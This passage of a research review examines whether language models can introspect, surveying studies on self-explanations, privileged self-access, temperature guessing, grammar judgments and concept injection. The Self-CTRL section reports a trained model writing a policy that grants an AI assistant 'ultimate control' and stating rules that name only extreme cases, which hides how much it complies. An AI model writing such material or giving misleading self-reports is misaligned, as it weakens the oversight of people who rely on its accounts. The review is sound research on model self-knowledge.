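The observers in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require several facts to answer. They wrote related questions in seven ways, three using language models and four following linguistic rules, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

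Twenty-eight volunteers predicted the answers of a "robot", which was GPT-4, with and without its explanations. With the explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, an NSG of about 5 percent, which is well below the lowest score in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The sample was so small that this gain could be chance. Yet the explanations made people feel that they understood the model much better, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

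The volunteers' comments suggest that they predicted best when an explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question, and worse when it contained a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer. One volunteer noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

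Model judges gained far more from explanations than people did. On average, accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker judge and about 15 for a stronger one. But the judges could decline to predict an answer if they had too little information. If declining counted against their accuracy, some of the gain may come from declining less often once they had an explanation. The judges' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60 percent of the time, when chance agreement would be 50 percent. Results from model observers are therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation will help a person.

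In both studies, explanations helped observers that were themselves models, and weaker observers benefited more. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0 to 76.9 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4 to 84.2 percent.

The two studies differ in which mistakes the explanations corrected. Hong and Roth's judges tended to repeat the model's first answer, and explanations usually made them do so less. The observers in the other study expected the answer to change too often. Qwen3-32B predicted a change in 38.8 percent of the cases where there was none, and explanations cut this to 20.4 percent. An explanation that argues for the first answer might reduce this error just by making that answer seem more settled. But this can't be how explanations helped Hong and Roth's judges, because they became less likely to repeat the first answer.

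### Help from general knowledge

A report can improve an observer's predictions without containing anything that only the model could know. Suppose a model writes that it will explain how explosives were used in mining but won't give instructions for making them. It could have learned from its training text that chat assistants usually behave this way, and a different company's model could have written the same report. An observer unfamiliar with chat assistants might improve from 60 to 80 percent accuracy after reading it, for an NSG of 0.5. An observer who already knew how assistants behave would start at 80 percent and gain nothing from the same report.

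The gain therefore depends on both what the report contains and what the observer already knows. This may be why weaker observers benefit more, and it is why a comparison with another model's explanation is better evidence about privileged access than the gain alone.

Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) provides further evidence that a model's explanations also help an observer predict other models. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini tried to predict each model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. Seeing Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 percentage points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller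 part from information specific to the model.

Even that smaller part may not be self-knowledge. In one example, the observer has to predict the model's answer to a question about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and the reasoning it receives already includes the observation that the passage never mentions such an office. The observer can predict correctly by copying this conclusion, without learning how the model generally deals with trick questions.

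The kind of explanation also mattered. Short justifications given with the answer improved predictions by 2.8 to 4.5 points, compared with 18.4 to 24.0 for step-by-step reasoning. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, the explanations that Qwen models wrote for users were more helpful than their reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning was over five times as long. Reasoning can give an observer relevant facts when a passage contains the answers, but a short list of what the model considers important may be more useful when it judges whether an employee will quit.

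### Observers that bypass the explanation

An observer that can work out an answer for itself may make little use of the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested for this shortcut in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Their observers were four language models with up to 15 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B from 2026. Each had to predict the output of text classifiers, programs that sort texts by, for example, the writer's emotion or the profession described in a biography.

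The researchers chose test texts so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. An observer that always gave the true category would therefore score 50 percent. But observers given only the task description and category names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, scored above 70 percent on several datasets. To reach 70 percent, an observer must match at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors, because matching all of its correct answers contributes only 50 percentage points. Apparently, the same texts misled both the observers and the classifier.

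Adding explanations usually made little difference, and their quality seemed to matter little. When the categories were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described the concept relevant to dentists with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another used "Scholarship" and "Professor". Observers averaged 71.2 percent with either method. Explanations made the clearest difference on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which observers found harder.

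One remedy is to hide the category names behind labels such as "Class_0", so that observers have to learn what each label means, but Poché and colleagues found that this creates a different shortcut. They wrote an explanation that only matched each label to its category, for instance "Class_0" to "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method they tested, although it contained nothing about how the classifier decides.

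The shortcut doesn't cancel the gains in the earlier studies. An observer that ignores the explanation and judges the patient for itself should make the same prediction with or without the explanation, and so add nothing to the gain. The gains may even understate how much information the explanations contain. Poché and colleagues don't claim that observers never used the explanations, and they tested explanations of classifiers rather than models' accounts of themselves.

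The study does undermine the use of raw accuracy as evidence. An observer that predicts a model correctly 80 percent of the time after reading its explanation may have needed the explanation for very few of those predictions. The leaked labels also show that a real gain can come from the wrong kind of information. On StrategyQA, for example, an explanation may supply a fact that answers the new question. The observer then gets better at answering the question, and so at predicting any model that usually answers correctly.

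Comparing a model's own explanations with another model's partly controls for leakage, because both should leak much the same facts. Leakage could therefore account for most of the gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but it doesn't easily explain the 1.7 to 4.3 point advantage of a model's own explanations over another model's.

### Training reports and behaviour to agree

Developers could also train a model so that its reports and behaviour match. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. The model wrote a rule describing how it handles a category of requests, such as those involving discrimination. In a separate context, it responded to a request from that category. Eight copies of the model, each instructed to favour a different ethical outlook, judged whether the response complied with the rule. The training rewarded agreement between the rule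 and the response.

Explanation training increases agreement between a model's rules and its responses by changing the rules, and behaviour training does so by changing the responses. The researchers also combined the two methods. To measure the effect, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the relevant rule. In another test, Gemini read a rule and wrote requests that the model should refuse if the rule was accurate.

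| Training | NSG | Refused requests that its rule said to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanation | 0.81 | 92% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% |

Behaviour training cut the model's failure rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 15 to 0.5 percent. It also made the model more likely to refuse when its rules predicted a refusal. But the rules became even less useful to an observer predicting how the model would respond to borderline requests. If Gemini correctly predicted the response to 80 requests in 100 without a rule, an NSG of −0.29 would mean that it predicted only 74 correctly with one.

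In one example, someone asked the model to write a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. After behaviour training, the model refused. Its rule for this category was that it wouldn't claim to be conscious or to have emotions. All eight judges found the refusal consistent with the rule, but the rule would have misled an observer, who would have had no reason to expect a refusal.

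Pres and colleagues also rewarded a version of the model for responses it would endorse, without showing the judge any rule. This version was slightly better at refusing the requests Gemini had written than the version given behaviour training. So a model's behaviour can come to match its reports because it acts more as people expect an assistant to, even if the training never uses those reports.

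Explanation training had the opposite effect, and its NSG of 0.81 is far above anything in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The rules became more predictive, but often because they named only extreme cases. When asked about the same category, the explanation-trained model said it wouldn't give instructions for hacking credit card systems or describe methods of suicide. It then wrote the policy giving the assistant control. An observer could infer from such a rule that the model will do almost anything short of the worst, and so correctly predict its response to most borderline requests.

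One sentence about how rarely the model refuses might have helped Gemini just as much, but the study doesn't report that comparison. The narrower rules may also have made the other test easier, because they led Gemini to write more blatant requests. One was for instructions on engineering a deadly virus, which the model would probably have refused before training too.

A simpler experiment in the same study avoids vague rules. The researchers trained Llama to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 imaginary coins, each with its own hidden bias. For half the coins, they also trained it to state the bias. They then used explanation training on 40 of the remaining coins, rewarding the model when the bias it stated fitted the flips it produced. They used the last ten coins to test whether it could describe biases it had never practised stating.

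R² measures the fit, and is 1 if every stated bias is exactly right and 0 if the statements are no better than giving the average bias for every coin. On the ten test coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64 when the model's statements were compared with its own flips. A version that had directly learned the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of biases, since it could state a tendency it had previously only acted on.

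Even so, this wouldn't count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition, which excludes facts that the training data implies. Llama's training included flips of all 100 coins, so anyone with the same data could work out a coin's bias by counting heads.

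## The objection that an outsider with the same information does as well

One group of sceptics thinks that whether a model introspects depends on what an outsider could work out, as with the bias of Llama's coins. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

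If models could introspect, people could find out how honest or how sure a model is without relying on outside evaluators. But if an evaluator who reads the same text can tell just as well, asking the model adds nothing. This objection can hold even when a model describes itself accurately, because the model could be using general knowledge of language models that other models also have.

### What the criterion requires

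Song and colleagues were replying to Comşa and Shanahan, who had proposed a less demanding definition earlier in 2025. Under that definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Their example used temperature, a setting that makes a model pick less likely words more often as it is raised. A model wrote a sentence about elephants, then judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. Because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the judgment, a correct judgment counted as introspection.

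Song and colleagues reply with the example of a patient whose temperature is taken while they sleep. When the patient wakes up, someone shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The patient reads it and answers correctly. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the answer, so this meets the thin definition, but anyone in the room could have given the same answer. The elephant sentence is like the thermometer, because another reader could use it to guess the model's sampling temperature.

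One part of the stricter criterion is that the model's process has to be more reliable than the outsider's, though not perfect. A person who sometimes misjudges their own mood may still know it better than anyone watching them.

The model also has to do better than any outside process with the same information, not just the one an experimenter tried. One outsider that does as well is enough to show that the model fails, but no experiment can test every possible outsider, so a pass is always provisional.

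The limit on computation is needed because a model is a program. Someone with a copy of it and unlimited time could work out any of its internal states, so without the limit no model could pass. Song and colleagues count the amount of computation, so a model gets no credit just because the outsider has slower hardware. The outsider must also have no special knowledge of the situation, which presumably excludes an experimenter who knows the temperature because they set it.

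### Guessing the temperature

To test the elephant example, Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. They requested a factual sentence, a crazy one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran every combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2.

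The models' answers depended much more on the request than on the temperature. Every model nearly always said "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. Three of the four also said "high" more often when the sentence was about an imaginary creature. The models seem to have judged how creative the sentence was, which the wording of the request could change at any temperature.

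The second study compared a model with outsiders. It used only sentences written at temperatures up to 0.5 or from 1.5 upwards, and had three conditions:

- **Self-reflection:** the model that wrote the sentence judges its own temperature in the same reply.
- **Within-model prediction:** the same model sees the sentence in a separate prompt, with a description of the original request, and judges the temperature of the model that wrote it.
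- **Across-model prediction:** a different model makes the same judgment from the same text.

Six settings were low and six were high, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Accuracy was no better than chance in any condition, and self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction.

A model has one possible private way to infer its temperature, so asking about it may be fair even though temperature is applied after the network computes its probabilities. While writing, the model computes how likely each next word is, and a sentence with many low-probability words would suggest a high temperature. Those probabilities are still available to the model when it reflects in the same reply, while another model would have to estimate them itself. The four models apparently didn't use this information.

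The result refutes the claim that these models can identify their own temperature. It illustrates the general objection less well, because the outsiders were guessing too. The objection is strongest when a model clearly succeeds and an outsider does equally well.

### Judging grammar

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, an earlier study by three of the same researchers, is more informative about success. Linguists often ask people whether a sentence sounds right and treat the answer as evidence of the speaker's mental grammar. Song, Hu and Mahowald asked whether this method works for language models, whose preferences an experimenter can also measure directly.

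They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". The direct measure of a model's preference is

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability the model assigns to the whole sentence. For the other measure, they asked the model questions such as which sentence is better English, and compared the probabilities of its answering "1" and "2". They asked each either-or question with the sentences in both orders and averaged the results. If a model favours a sentence by 3 points when it comes first and by 1 point when it comes second, the average is 2, which cancels its bias towards the first option.

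The study covered 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. The models usually favored the grammatical sentence on both measures, so they understood the task. But each model's stated judgments agreed only weakly with its own probabilities. After correcting for chance, agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

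A model's judgments could still have matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's. To check, the researchers correlated each model's judgments with the direct preferences of every model, including itself. They used only the 294 pairs on which at least 5 percent of the models disagreed, since models can't be told apart by their answers on easy pairs.

### The similarity argument

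A model's judgments might match its own probabilities best even if it has no access to them. Suppose two models trained on similar text both prefer "are" after "keys" and also give similar answers to questions about grammar. The first model's answers will then match the second model's probabilities fairly well, and better than they match those of a very different model. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so its answers should match its own probabilities best.

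Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore look for a same-model effect, in which a model's judgments match its own probabilities more closely than its similarity to other models would predict. They measure similarity in two ways. The first ranks models by how closely they are related: the model itself, versions trained with different random choices, versions with and without training as assistants, models from the same family, and unrelated models. The second is the correlation between two models' direct preferences.

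The researchers found no same-model effect. More similar models matched each other better, but after accounting for similarity, the researchers found that models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. The correlations were low, never above 0.25, even for a model paired with itself.

A second experiment tested word prediction. Each item was an unfinished text with two possible last words, such as "marriage" and "fielder" for a sentence about a proposal by Van Gogh. The researchers made 1,000 items from each of four sources: Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random words. Items from the last two have no right answer, so a model's own habits can influence its choice more. Again there was no same-model effect, and none appeared in either experiment when the analysis was limited to models with at least 70 billion parameters.

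One weakness of this method is that every model has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself. The researchers therefore had to estimate what similarity alone would produce at that point by extending a line fitted to less similar pairs. The OLMo models offer a more direct comparison, because some of them differ only in the random order of their training data. The table shows how well the judgments of OLMo models matched direct preferences, on average:

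| Material | Correlation with other OLMo models' preferences | Correlation with own preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs with some disagreement | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but near-twins are so similar that even real access might produce only a tiny difference. Suppose two twins' direct preferences correlate at 0.95, and the first twin's judgments come from its own preferences plus enough noise that they correlate with those preferences at 0.20. Those judgments will then correlate with the second twin's preferences at 0.19, a gap of 0.01 that would be easy to miss.

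Another problem is that only three of the eight grammar prompts and two of the six word-prediction prompts asked what the model itself would produce. The others asked about English, and answering those correctly doesn't require a model to report its own probabilities. Questions about English suit the researchers' interest in linguistic method, since linguists ask people about sentences in the same way, but they are a weaker test of whether a model can report on itself when asked.

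Both studies used models released by mid-2025, and nobody appears to have repeated either on models from 2026. Song, Hu and Mahowald acknowledge that larger, closed models might give a different result.

### Applying the criterion to self-prediction

Binder and colleagues compared a model, M1, with an outsider fine-tuned on the same kind of facts, and M1 predicted its own behavior better than the outsider did. Whether this meets the criterion depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. Song and colleagues let a third party prompt the model, arguing that anyone could do so and infer its temperature from the text. Suppose a third party wants to know the second letter of the country M1 would name after Laos, Peru and Fiji. By the same rule, it can send M1 the ordinary prompt, get "Togo" and read off the "o". This takes about as much effort as asking M1 for a forecast and is far more reliable,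 because M1's forecasts were right only about half the time.

A reading of the criterion this strict excludes the best-known positive result. Song and colleagues don't apply the criterion this strictly, and they cite the experiment as evidence of privileged self-access in larger, fine-tuned models. To be consistent with their criterion, they would have to bar the outsider from asking the model the same question.

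The limit on computation would favour self-prediction for longer outputs. Forecasting the name of a story's main character takes far less computation than writing the story, so a model that could make such forecasts reliably would save people the computation of running it in full. But Binder and colleagues' models failed to predict these longer outputs. GPT-5.2's forecasts of the choices it would make after reasoning also took much less computation than the reasoning, but that experiment had no outsider to compare them with.

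How well an outsider does also depends on what it is allowed to do in an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, for example between two condos. Each person had random weights for five features, and the training data included the people's choices but not their weights. When the models were asked how heavily they weighed each feature, their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind the models' own choices. Untrained models' answers showed essentially no correlation, so common sense about what people want in a condo wasn't enough to answer correctly.

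An outsider who sees only the question can't match the model's report, but one who can watch the trained model make choices can estimate the weights. *Can LLMs Introspect?* concludes that the model has privileged access relative to the first outsider but not the second. The limit on computation complicates this conclusion, because estimating five weights requires observing several choices, and the model has to be run for each one. To apply the criterion, someone would have to measure how accurate the outsider's estimates are when they use no more computation than the model's own report.

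### Applying it to answer-or-delegate games

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, an outsider could ask the model the question once, with no option to delegate, and read the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. This takes roughly as little computation as letting the model decide whether to delegate. Ackerman's results don't show that the model's choices identify its wrong answers better than those probabilities do, so the game doesn't meet the criterion if the outsider can see the probabilities.

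An outsider limited to the text is a fairer comparison for models whose probabilities aren't disclosed. Ackerman comes closest to this comparison in his check on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the outsider. Sonnet's choices contained information about its correctness that Gemini's forecasts lacked. Ackerman's controls for surface cues don't provide this comparison, because they only cover the cues he listed.

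That is weaker than what the criterion requires. Suppose Sonnet's choices correctly sort 60 of 100 questions into those it can answer and those it can't, and Gemini's forecasts correctly sort 70. Sonnet could correctly sort some of the questions that Gemini missorts, in which case its choices would add information even though Gemini is more reliable overall. To show that Sonnet meets the criterion, one would have to compare the two scores directly and then try other outsiders.

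### What a fair outsider needs

For a fair comparison, the outsider needs the same text as the model, including any record of the model's past behaviour, and a similar amount of computation. *Strangers to Themselves* gave models their own measured history and asked them to predict their behaviour. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same history, reached 0.28. The analyst may just have been better at interpreting data, so the result doesn't prove that the models had no private information. But the models still failed the test, because the criterion allows any outsider, including a more capable one.

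The outsider can also be much simpler than a language model. Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations. The models learned to label new sentences correctly, so they seemed to have access to those activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that, for one type of label, a simple classifier did as well as the models or better using only the numbers that represent the input words before the network processes them. For another type, the researchers scrambled the connection between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, and Llama 3.1's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the most common label.

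*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) redesigned a related experiment so that the text wouldn't help an outsider. A model had to repeat the same sentence 50 times and was told to make the score it received after each repetition as high as possible. The score came from a classifier that measured, for example, how positive the sentence looked in the model's activations. The prompt didn't explain this, and the sentence never changed, so a reader couldn't tell what the score measured.

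Four Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models showed only small and inconsistent control over their activations. In the sentiment test, the activations became more positive over the 50 turns whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. The design excludes the outsider very effectively, but the task is also hard, because the model has to discover what is being scored and then change it while writing the same words. A model with some access to its activations could still fail.

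The outsider should also be as similar to the model as possible. Binder and colleagues used different models with different training text as outsiders. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* has the same weakness, because it compared a model's own explanations only with those from other model families. A model's own explanations were more useful even when the other model was stronger, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. But a closely related model with the same general outlook might have written equally useful explanations.

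### Replies to the similarity argument

The advantage in self-prediction held in both directions between Llama and GPT-4o, so it can't come from one model being the better predictor. But similarity would produce the same pattern, since each model is more similar to itself than to the other.

A better reply is that the outsider could use examples of M1's behaviour to make up for being a different model, but more examples stopped helping long before it caught up. If similarity explains M1's advantage, it must be a kind that another model can't acquire from such examples, which starts to look like privileged access.

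Jack Lindsey of Anthropic takes roughly this view in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He accepts that models predict themselves better and that Song, Hu and Mahowald found no same-model effect. He attributes the advantage to a model's privileged access to its own learned abstractions, the concepts and habits it formed in training. He doesn't think the results show that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes anything. On this reading, similarity and access describe the same fact, because a model predicting itself with its own network has exactly the right abstractions, while another model has only approximate ones.

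Lindsey also prefers Song and colleagues' definition of introspection to Binder and colleagues', which he thinks wrongly includes what a model can infer by reading its own output. The two sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. *Can LLMs Introspect?* makes a similar point about models trained to describe their own activations, which they describe better than other models can. A model already works in its own internal format, while an outsider has to learn to translate it. The paper treats this advantage as a consequence of how the models are built, not as evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

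The sceptics leave open the possibility that a model could have privileged access. In another experiment, Lindsey added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a Claude model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The prompt was the same with or without the vector, so reading it would not help an outsider detect or name the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did both about 20 percent of the time under the best settings. Lederman and Mahowald, who both co-wrote the paper that proposed the third-party criterion, call this a demonstration of privileged access in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026).

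Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model claimed to detect an injection in its control trials without one (30 and 50 trials, respectively). They also injected a concept and asked the model whether *another* model had received an injection. With injections at some layers, the models said yes to this question as often as to the question about themselves, which suggests that the injection only made them more likely to say yes. At other layers, they said yes more often about themselves, and Lederman and Mahowald consider the effect genuine there.

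The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems to describe these results fairly, provided the outsider isn't allowed to run the model on the same question.

### Separating similarity from access

The two explanations predict different results when two nearly identical models give different answers. Researchers could fine-tune two models, which share a design and training text and differ only in the random choices made during training, to predict the first model's answers, using the same number of examples for each. If the models give the same ordinary answer to 900 of 1,000 prompts, those 900 can't separate the explanations, because the second model can predict the first's answer correctly by working out its own.

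On the other 100, the first model might continue the list of countries with "Togo" and its twin with "Chad". If the first model's forecasts draw on its own tendency to say "Togo", it should predict its own answers better than the twin predicts them. If they draw only on knowledge the two models share, both should do equally well. The experimenter would then have both models predict the twin's answers, in case one is better at forecasting in general.

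The OLMo models make this practical because their developers have published versions trained with different random seeds. Song, Hu and Mahowald already compared these versions, but across whole sets of items, without singling out the items on which the versions disagreed. They also tested the models without fine-tuning, whereas Binder and colleagues' models mostly needed fine-tuning to predict themselves at all.

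## Whether using an internal state counts as introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel say that a model could have information about itself that no fair outsider can match and still not introspect. They accept that introspection requires privileged access but add a second-order condition. The model must base its report on a state that represents something about another of its states, such as the fact that an answer was a guess.

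Self-simulation could give a model privileged access without meeting this condition. A model that internally computes "Fuji" and then outputs its second letter, "u", uses information that an outsider may lack. But it only has to represent the mountain's name and spelling, and doesn't have to represent the name as its own future answer.

### Using a state without representing it

Everything a language model does depends on its hidden states, the activations at each layer. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it relies on activations that encode the review's tone. Nobody takes this as a sign of introspection, because the classification is about the review. Singh and colleagues argue that it is also not a sign of introspection when a model predicts a label that a researcher has computed from the model's activations. The model could predict the label with the same sort of processing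 it uses to classify a review.

Introspection has been compared to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them, for example by checking whether two stored items are numbers or text before adding them. Language models always use their hidden states, but to meet the second-order condition they must also represent those states, as a reflective program does with its values.

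Accurate reports of internal states can't settle whether a model is introspecting, as a simple rule shows. The activations at one point in a model form a vector, whose length is its norm. Suppose the norm is normally 10 and a researcher adds a vector of length 6 at right angles, which raises the norm to √(10² + 6²), or about 11.7. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm exceeds 11 would detect the change. Its report would be accurate, an internal change would have caused it, and nobody who saw only the prompt could match its accuracy. But the rule would respond only to a length, and it need not represent activations as activations.

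A very accurate model might still work like this rule. Singh and colleagues mention a version of Qwen2.5-32B that other researchers fine-tuned to detect added vectors. It detected 95.5 percent of them with no false alarms, but the training may have only installed a detector for that task.

Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They do describe evidence that would help. A signal that represents abnormal processing should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model should use it as information about the model, for instance to hedge an answer. It should also track the abnormality itself, not just something that usually accompanies it. One could test the norm rule by altering the activation vector without lengthening it, or by finding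 ordinary prompts that lengthen it.

### Labels that a simple classifier can predict

Some experiments cited as evidence of introspection may not require privileged access. In Ji-An and colleagues' test, models read sentences describing everyday acts and predicted labels computed from their own activations. Some of the labels came from a classifier trained to detect immoral acts, so a model could predict them just by judging whether the act was immoral.

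When Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by shuffling the moral labels before training the classifier, Llama 3.1's success almost disappeared at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. The original success therefore didn't require access to the activations. But the result is weaker evidence that the models lack access, because shuffling makes the classifier pick out an arbitrary direction in the activations, which may be hard to learn from a few hundred examples even for a model with access.

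The other experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicting beliefs. A model knows that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt contains evidence that it is Rome. The researchers copied the model's hidden states, one at a time, into a new prompt that asked the model to describe whatever the copied state represented. They then measured how dominant each belief was:

belief dominance = hidden states that led the model to mention the name / (answer tokens × layers).

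A five-token answer in an 80-layer model has 400 hidden states. If 100 of them led the model to mention Paris, the dominance of Paris would be 0.25. The researchers sorted the scores into three groups, showed the model 30 examples, and asked it to predict the group.

Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to do the same using only the numbers that represent two names before the network processes them. One classifier received the true and false answers, here Paris and Rome, and another received the subject and the false answer, France and Rome. Neither received the rest of the prompt or any sign that it contained a false claim.

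| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true belief | Llama 3 70B, false belief | Gemma 3 27B, true belief | Gemma 3 27B, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given the subject and false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier given the true and false answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on a simple cue, such as how common the names are. The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30. But it shows that the names alone contain enough information to match the models' performance. Singh and colleagues don't claim that every experiment of this type must have the same flaw.

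### Altered activations and altered prompts

Lindsey's concept-injection experiment avoids this flaw. It tested whether Claude models could notice a vector added to their activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that the released Claude models never claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 control trials.

Lindsey's definition of introspection includes something like the second-order condition. He imagines stimulating neurons that push a model to say "love". If asked what it is thinking about, the model might say "I am thinking about love" without having recognised its state before it said "love". He therefore asks the model whether it notices an injected thought, because a push towards a particular word doesn't by itself produce a "yes". He takes a "yes" as indirect evidence that the model has registered something about its own state, but says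 the experiment doesn't demonstrate this directly.

The norm rule would also give a "yes", as would a model that detected only that something was odd. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where its activations are altered. Singh and colleagues separated unusual states from altered activations by adding trials in which they altered only the prompt, beginning it with a line such as "You are obsessed with sushi". They used 32 concepts, including Zurich and patience.

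They tested five open models from 2024 and 2025. For the injection trials, they searched for the layer and strength at which each model detected the vector most accurately. At first the models could only say whether or not they detected an injected thought. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern most clearly, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also called many altered prompts injections. The figures for the other three models are the percentages of trials on which they claimed an injection:

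| Model | No alteration | Altered activations | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

Gemma claimed an injection over four times as often when the researchers had altered the prompt as when they had injected something. This may be partly because it had no way to report an altered prompt, so Singh and colleagues then offered that as a third answer. The models still confused the two. With one of the two wordings they tried, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

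| What the researchers did | Said "no alteration" | Said "injected thought" | Said "altered prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Altered the activations | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Altered the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama gave the two explanations almost equally often after a real injection. But its answers contain a weak signal. When Llama reported any alteration, it attributed the alteration to an injection 52 percent of the time after a real injection and 38 percent after an altered prompt. Detection also varied greatly between concepts, so this difference may not mean much.

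A model can recognise the altered prompts without introspecting, because the instruction to be obsessed with sushi is in the text. Llama still reported no alteration in 55 percent of these trials. Some of its failure may therefore come from not understanding the task, which would make the test less informative about self-knowledge.

Singh and colleagues also note that a model could represent what is in its hidden states without representing how it got there. Such a model would fail their test despite meeting the second-order condition. Another model could pass without meeting the condition, for example by using one simple detector for added vectors and another for pushy prompts. The experiment shows that detecting an injection is weak evidence that a model is specially aware of its activations, but it doesn't show that the models lack such awareness.

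Claude might do better. In another of Lindsey's experiments, he injected a word such as "bread" while a Claude model read an unrelated sentence. The models named the word as a thought and still copied the sentence at rates well above chance. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their version on Claude because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations.

### The same dispute about animals

Researchers who study animals have argued for years about whether an animal that acts on its uncertainty must represent that uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that a metacognitive process must be *about* another mental process, not just control or monitor it. Attention controls perception, for instance, but nobody considers it metacognitive. In their terms, thinking that the left-hand line is longer is first-order, while thinking that one is uncertain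 whether it is longer is higher-order.

Carruthers and Williams explain opting out as a response to risk. A monkey facing two lines of nearly equal length imagines choosing each one and expects a dull time-out either way, so it prefers to skip the trial. The monkey's uncertainty affects what it does, but the monkey doesn't have to notice that it is uncertain. People in the same experiments say they skipped because they felt unsure, but Carruthers and Williams think this proves little, since people readily interpret their own behaviour afterwards.

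Experiments with capuchin monkeys give their account some support. In early experiments, capuchins made poor use of the option to skip, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that they were just less sensitive to risk, since guessing between two options wins half the time. When other researchers raised the number of options to six, so that guessing won less than 20 percent of the time, capuchins began to skip the difficult trials.

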